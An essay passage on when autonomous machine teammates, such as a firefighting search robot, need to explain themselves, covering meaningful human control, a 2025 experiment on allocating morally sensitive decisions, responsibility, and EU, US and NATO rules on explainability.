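Seeing the machine at work can sometimes take the place of an explanation. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study by Stubbs and colleagues in which scientists working with a robot in a desert were puzzled by some of its decisions. Stubbs and colleagues concluded that the scientists could have sorted out the problems if they had been able to watch the robot carry out its commands. A firefighter standing on the stairs with a torch might see that a robot's track has jammed, but one who is two rooms away in the smoke has to rely on the robot's report.

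### Two remarks from the Sonalysts survey

Two researchers whose survey answers appear in the Sonalysts report *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* gave reasons for not asking too much of machine teammates. One agreed that teammates should be explainable, but complained that the survey was "asking for a LOT" and warned against missing the good in pursuit of the perfect. The complaint is understandable, because the survey had just listed many desirable abilities. The other researcher was tempted to agree strongly with nearly all of them, but thought an agent with every one was "impossibly far out".

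The warning fits the advice to aim for sufficient support. A robot that reliably reports which rooms it has skipped is useful even if it cannot explain its route. But an imperfect explanation is not always better than none. Wood argues that people may trust a machine less if its explanations turn out to be wrong than if it never offered any, because its silence makes clear that they have to judge for themselves.

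The other respondent thought that teammates "don't necessarily have to be explainable", since much of the AI that researchers work with isn't "that explainable". The survey's summary turned this into the stronger claim that current AI is not explainable. Even the milder version is a weak argument about what teams need, because they may need something that current AI can't provide. The remark is more convincing as practical advice to Sonalysts, which would have struggled to fill its testbed with agents that nobody could yet build.

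That was in 2023. Machines built on language models can now explain almost any action fluently, in ordinary words and on request, so designers can no longer object that explanations are unavailable. But by the respondent's definition, an explainable teammate also lets people adjust their own behaviour to its decisions, which takes more than fluency. In the experiment by Hong and Roth, GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their ability to predict its answers. So although machines can now produce explanations, the respondent's remark is still partly right if it means that people cannot safely act on them.

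### When a team needs an explanation

Search dogs and silent game partners show that a machine can be a good teammate without explaining itself. A team must be able to predict and direct its members well enough to do their shared work. An explanation becomes necessary when nothing else can provide that ability in time. How often this happens depends on four factors.

*Interdependence* determines how much the partners have to predict. When a firefighter and a robot work on separate floors, status reports and warnings are enough, but when they share a corridor, the firefighter's next move depends on what the robot has just done and why.

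*Novelty* limits how far past experience applies. An experienced crew in an ordinary house fire may not need the robot to explain why it turns away from a hot room. But in a chemical plant, or with a robot updated the night before, the same crew should not assume that the robot will behave as it has in the past.

The stakes determine how much error the team can accept. Sixty consistent observations may be enough when a wrong prediction would delay the crew by a minute, but even 3,000 may not be enough when it could leave someone to die. Few crews will collect that many before the robot or the kind of building changes.

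A team that has practiced together for months needs fewer explanations during a fire, but people with only a few seconds at a door can't take in much. When there is no time to give a reason, the team needs a procedure it has already agreed on, such as treating every room the robot skips as unsearched.

The hardest case combines tight interdependence, an unfamiliar building and a life at risk. The firefighter then needs a short, reliable reason before deciding about the door. If the robot cannot give one, the crew can still rely on it less, for example by using it to find extra victims but never to conclude that a room is empty.

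## Whether responsibility and law require explanations

Suppose someone dies in a room that the robot reported as empty. Nobody can discipline the robot or take it to court, so an inquiry will look for a person to answer for the death. It might be the firefighter who believed the report, the commander who sent the robot in or the engineer who approved it. One argument for requiring explanations starts from the position these people are in:

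1. A person has to answer for what the team does.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and influence.
3. With an autonomous partner, they can foresee and influence what happens only if the partner explains itself.

If all three premises are true, a fire service should not deploy a machine that cannot explain itself, however many victims it finds.

The second premise describes fair blame better than it describes the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple kind of causal control. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court might therefore order a manufacturer to compensate the victim's family without finding that anyone foresaw the death, but it would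 struggle to convict a firefighter who had no way of knowing the report was wrong.

The third premise is harder to defend, for the same reason as in the argument from coordination: training and testing can often replace explanations.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. It refers to the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Including a person in the process is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not control it in any useful sense.

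Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, and a system has to meet both.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If those reasons or facts had been different, it would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies correctly, but was found to do so by detecting snow in the background. The robot that turned away from noise instead of heat fails in the same way.

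*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both conditions. Suppose the robot's programmers know that it cannot see through glass but assume that the fire service will deal with this, while the commander accepts responsibility for the search but thinks the robot can see everything. Each meets only one condition, so nobody is in a position to prevent the death behind the partition.

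Neither condition requires the machine to explain itself or a person to approve every action. People can also keep control by limiting where the machine works. For example, planners can give self-driving cars a separate lane so that they never meet cyclists.

Operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and the conditions do give designers a duty to make that check reasonably easy. If a pilot has done the proper checks and a hidden fault still causes a crash, responsibility may trace back to the people who built or maintained the aircraft. Likewise, if a robot's unexplained behavior leads to a death, someone may still have to answer for it, because responsibility may move from the firefighter to someone who should have known more.

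The argument from responsibility is sound if its third premise requires understanding instead of explanation. As with coordination, an explanation is necessary only where nothing else can provide that understanding in time.

### An experiment with morally sensitive decisions

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested whether a machine's explanations affect how much responsibility people take. Each of the 72 participants searched two simulated burning office buildings, with a different software agent each time. The scenario drew on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its own robot.

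Some decisions in the search were morally sensitive, such as whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim. The agent predicted each decision's sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, then either kept the decision or assigned it to the participant. Participants could overrule the agent by taking over a decision or handing it back.

The predictions came from formulas fitted to 54 people's ratings of similar situations. For a rescue in a building above the safe temperature, with the victim far from the source of the fire, the formula reduces to:

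sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building could collapse)

The less autonomous agent handed over any decision rated above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5.0. With 40 minutes left, the rescue scores 4.47, so only the less autonomous agent would hand it over. With 20 minutes left, it scores 5.47 and both would hand it over. People in the earlier survey became uncomfortable, on average, with a machine deciding anything above about 4.2, so the more autonomous agent kept some decisions that people would rather it had passed on.

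| | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions handed to the participant | 71% | 19% |
| Trust in its morality (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in its ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Meaningful human control | 51% | 47% |

All the differences between the agents were significant except for trust in ability. The control score is the lowest of five measures, including how well participants understood the agent, whether they stepped in at the right times and how responsible they felt. A high score on one measure therefore can't make up for a low score on another.

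Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more machine autonomy, and participants did overrule the more autonomous agent more often. Their stated preferences are weaker evidence, because only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents. Of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. If people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would still occur about 8% of the time.

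The explanations showed all three groups the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who was to decide. One group saw nothing more. Another also saw how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the prediction. The third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

Participants who saw the consequences overruled the agents more often than the other groups did and took more decisions for themselves. The difference was clearest for the most sensitive decisions that the more autonomous agent had kept. But the overall link between the type of explanation and what people did was weak (0.09, where 1 is a perfect link). Across all three groups, participants took back only about 27% of the decisions above 4.2 that this agent had kept. Explanations made no significant difference to trust, the overall control score or the number of victims rescued.

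Verhagen and colleagues interpret the takeovers as people accepting greater moral responsibility. That is plausible, but people can also take over a decision because they doubt the machine's competence. In interviews with 22 participants, those who had seen consequences cited human control and responsibility five times as a reason for taking over, and cited the agent's ability or its fit with their own views just as often. Those who had seen the contributing features mentioned control and responsibility almost as often, four times.

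### Taking responsibility or taking the blame

Suppose the robot tells a firefighter that anyone sent in could die and that the victim could die if they wait, and the firefighter then decides what to do. This is a gain if we think a person should make such choices and the firefighter now makes this one knowing the risks. If the robot had made the choice without telling the firefighter, the firefighter would have been left responsible for something they never considered.

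The manufacturer also benefits. If the rescue goes wrong, the log will show that the robot gave a warning and a human chose to go ahead, though the firefighter may have had only five seconds to choose between two terrible options. The experiment gave a hint of this strain. A lack of operational control, which covers factors such as time pressure and keeping an overview, was the weakest link in 24% of cases when the explanation described consequences, and in about 16% with either of the other explanations.

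Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case in which a captain orders a man, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. On the reading they describe, responsibility traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. The people who decide when a robot hands over a decision also set up a choice, though with better motives. If they arrange for the firefighter to receive the decision too late to think it through, an explanation of the consequences doesn't relieve them of their share of the responsibility.

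The forecast also has to be right. The researchers knew how the simulated fires worked and wrote the list of consequences by hand, but a real robot would have to predict the consequences itself. If its forecast left out the risk of collapse, the firefighter would be choosing on false information, and whoever vouched for the forecast should be held responsible.

Explaining the consequences of a choice to a person therefore makes it fair to hold them more responsible only if they have enough time, an adequate forecast and the authority to refuse. An inquiry could check this if the log recorded what the robot told the firefighter, how long the firefighter had to respond and what they chose.

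### Reliability in place of reasons

Some philosophers think proven reliability can matter more than explanation. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) discusses a well-known version of this view, which the philosopher Alex John London proposed for medicine in 2019. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because experience showed that it relieved pain. London argues that when doctors understand causes this poorly, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms the patients whose diseases the explainable system misses. Similarly, if an opaque robot would find 90 out of 100 victims and an explainable one only 80, requiring explanations would mean finding ten fewer people.

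Buijsman replies that people can make inaccurate decisions even when they use an accurate system. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86% of the time. People were right 55.5% of the time without its advice and 53.9% with it, mostly because they stuck to their own answer when the AI disagreed. In Dell'Acqua's study of 181 recruiters, those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

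These results show that a fire service should test the firefighter and robot together, which London could accept. They don't yet show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have done little to improve people's reliance on AI, although explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check have worked in a few studies. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results, no one can argue against using it on the basis of results.

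His more useful proposal is that people need to be able to explain the final decision, which they can do even with an opaque system if it supports their judgement instead of replacing it. A firefighter who stays out of a room because the robot measured 400 °C can defend that decision without knowing how the robot chose its route. One who stays out because the robot reported "Room empty" can only cite the robot's report. The first arrangement makes it much easier to justify holding the firefighter responsible, but it also gives them more work in the middle of a fire.

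Explanations can also do harm by making people less careful. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that good human-machine teaming matters far more than explainability for the responsible military use of AI. An explainable system may give people the impression that they can use it with little risk of error, and so undermine the teamwork. Hong and Roth's experiment is a good example of what Wood fears, because the volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Wood does not argue against using explainable AI, only against overrating it.

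How far the warning applies depends on what the explanation contains. A message that justifies the machine's choice may well make its user less vigilant, but the participants who saw possible consequences stepped in more. After a mistake, a commander who has worked with a system and knows when to distrust it may still be unable to tell an inquiry why it flagged a particular person. The Forge, an Australian defence website, notes that it is often impossible to trace precisely why a deep learning model flagged someone as suspicious.

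### Which decisions need explaining, and by whose standard

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. A rule that all AI must be explainable would wrongly require explanations for harmless decisions too, and would keep useful systems out of harmless jobs.

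This is right about the robot's ordinary movements, since nobody needs to know why it passed a chair on the left. But an autonomous teammate makes thousands of small choices, and some become important only later. If the robot's turn around the chair took it past a child on the floor, that turn needs explaining. Robbins concedes that it would be very hard to establish in advance that an algorithm's decisions carry no risk. The practical answer is to have the robot record everything and report reasons only for decisions that affect people's safety.

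One of Robbins's own examples shows how easily a harmless system can become risky. Software that listens to emergency calls recognised cardiac arrest 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators. Robbins says the software can do no harm, since any case it misses would have been missed without it. In a footnote, he mentions the worry that operators may come to treat its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. A firefighter can likewise mistake a robot's silence about a room for a sign that the room is safe.

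Robbins also argues that an explanation of a machine-learning decision helps someone judge it only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, he says, engineers could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

This objection is less serious for a search robot. Any firefighter can recognise "I heard a voice" as a good reason to go to a door, but nobody can write simple rules for picking out a faint voice from the noise of a fire. People can know which considerations count and still need machine learning to detect them. The objection is stronger for loans, one of Robbins's main examples, because a program can read an applicant's income from a form without machine learning.

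Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people hold machines to a standard they do not meet themselves. Human decisions are often opaque too, as suggested by the shoppers who misreported why they chose their stockings. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two claims, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent.

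The second step is open to doubt even if the first is true. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. In a team, responsibility is a separate reason for a higher standard. A human colleague who misjudges a room can be questioned and can take a share of the blame. Because a robot can't take blame, its share falls on the people around it, who can reasonably ask for more information in return. The risk that identical robots share one fault is a further reason.

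Part of the objection still holds, because it would be unreasonable to reject a robot for its imperfect explanations if a human colleague's would be no better and the robot finds more people.

### What laws and official policies ask for

Official texts differ mainly on who should understand the machine: the person working with it, an auditor or investigator who examines it before or after use, or a member of the public affected by its decisions.

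| Text | Force | Working partner | Auditor or investigator | Affected public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, if they oversee the system | Yes | For some decisions |
| EU aviation guidance | Guidance | Yes | Yes | No |
| US Defense Department policy | Internal rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Not specified | Yes | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |

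The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, these systems must be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limits, but need to cover its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

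These articles require understanding more than reasons. They don't guarantee that the person in the corridor will have that understanding, because the overseer could be a commander outside, watching a screen. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of AI's role. EU data protection law may create a similar right for fully automated decisions about individuals, although Robbins notes that lawyers have disputed whether it does.

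As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2026 to the uses on its high-risk list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the current consolidated text is a safer source for them than the 2024 original. The high-risk list includes software that sets priorities for dispatching firefighters but does not name search robots. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

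The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning comes closer to what a teammate needs. It covers human-AI teaming and distinguishes explainability for developers and investigators from *operational explainability*, which is for the people using the system, such as pilots. They should receive understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the system produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. The agency asks developers to work out which outputs need explaining, much as Robbins would want. The guidance is not binding in itself, but in November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.

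The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". A weapon with a clear status display and well-trained operators can meet both requirements without giving reasons for each action. The department's "traceable" principle, from 2020, is aimed more at auditors. It calls for the staff concerned to understand the technology and how developers built it, and for others to be able to inspect the methods, data and documentation.

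NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", calls for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", and refers to reviews and to checks by NATO or its members. It doesn't specify who has to understand the application, or how quickly. A technical report that satisfies a reviewer could therefore meet the principle but be useless to a soldier. None of the military texts provides for public explanations, which an enemy could also read.

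The EU's Machinery Regulation is less famous but comes closest to meeting the firefighter's needs. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines whose behaviour evolves through learning and that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, designers must make such a machine communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". A search robot with learned behaviour could well fall under this requirement. A robot that follows fixed rules, or that was on the market before that date, probably would not, so a fire service that wanted it to explain its planned actions would have to specify that in the contract.
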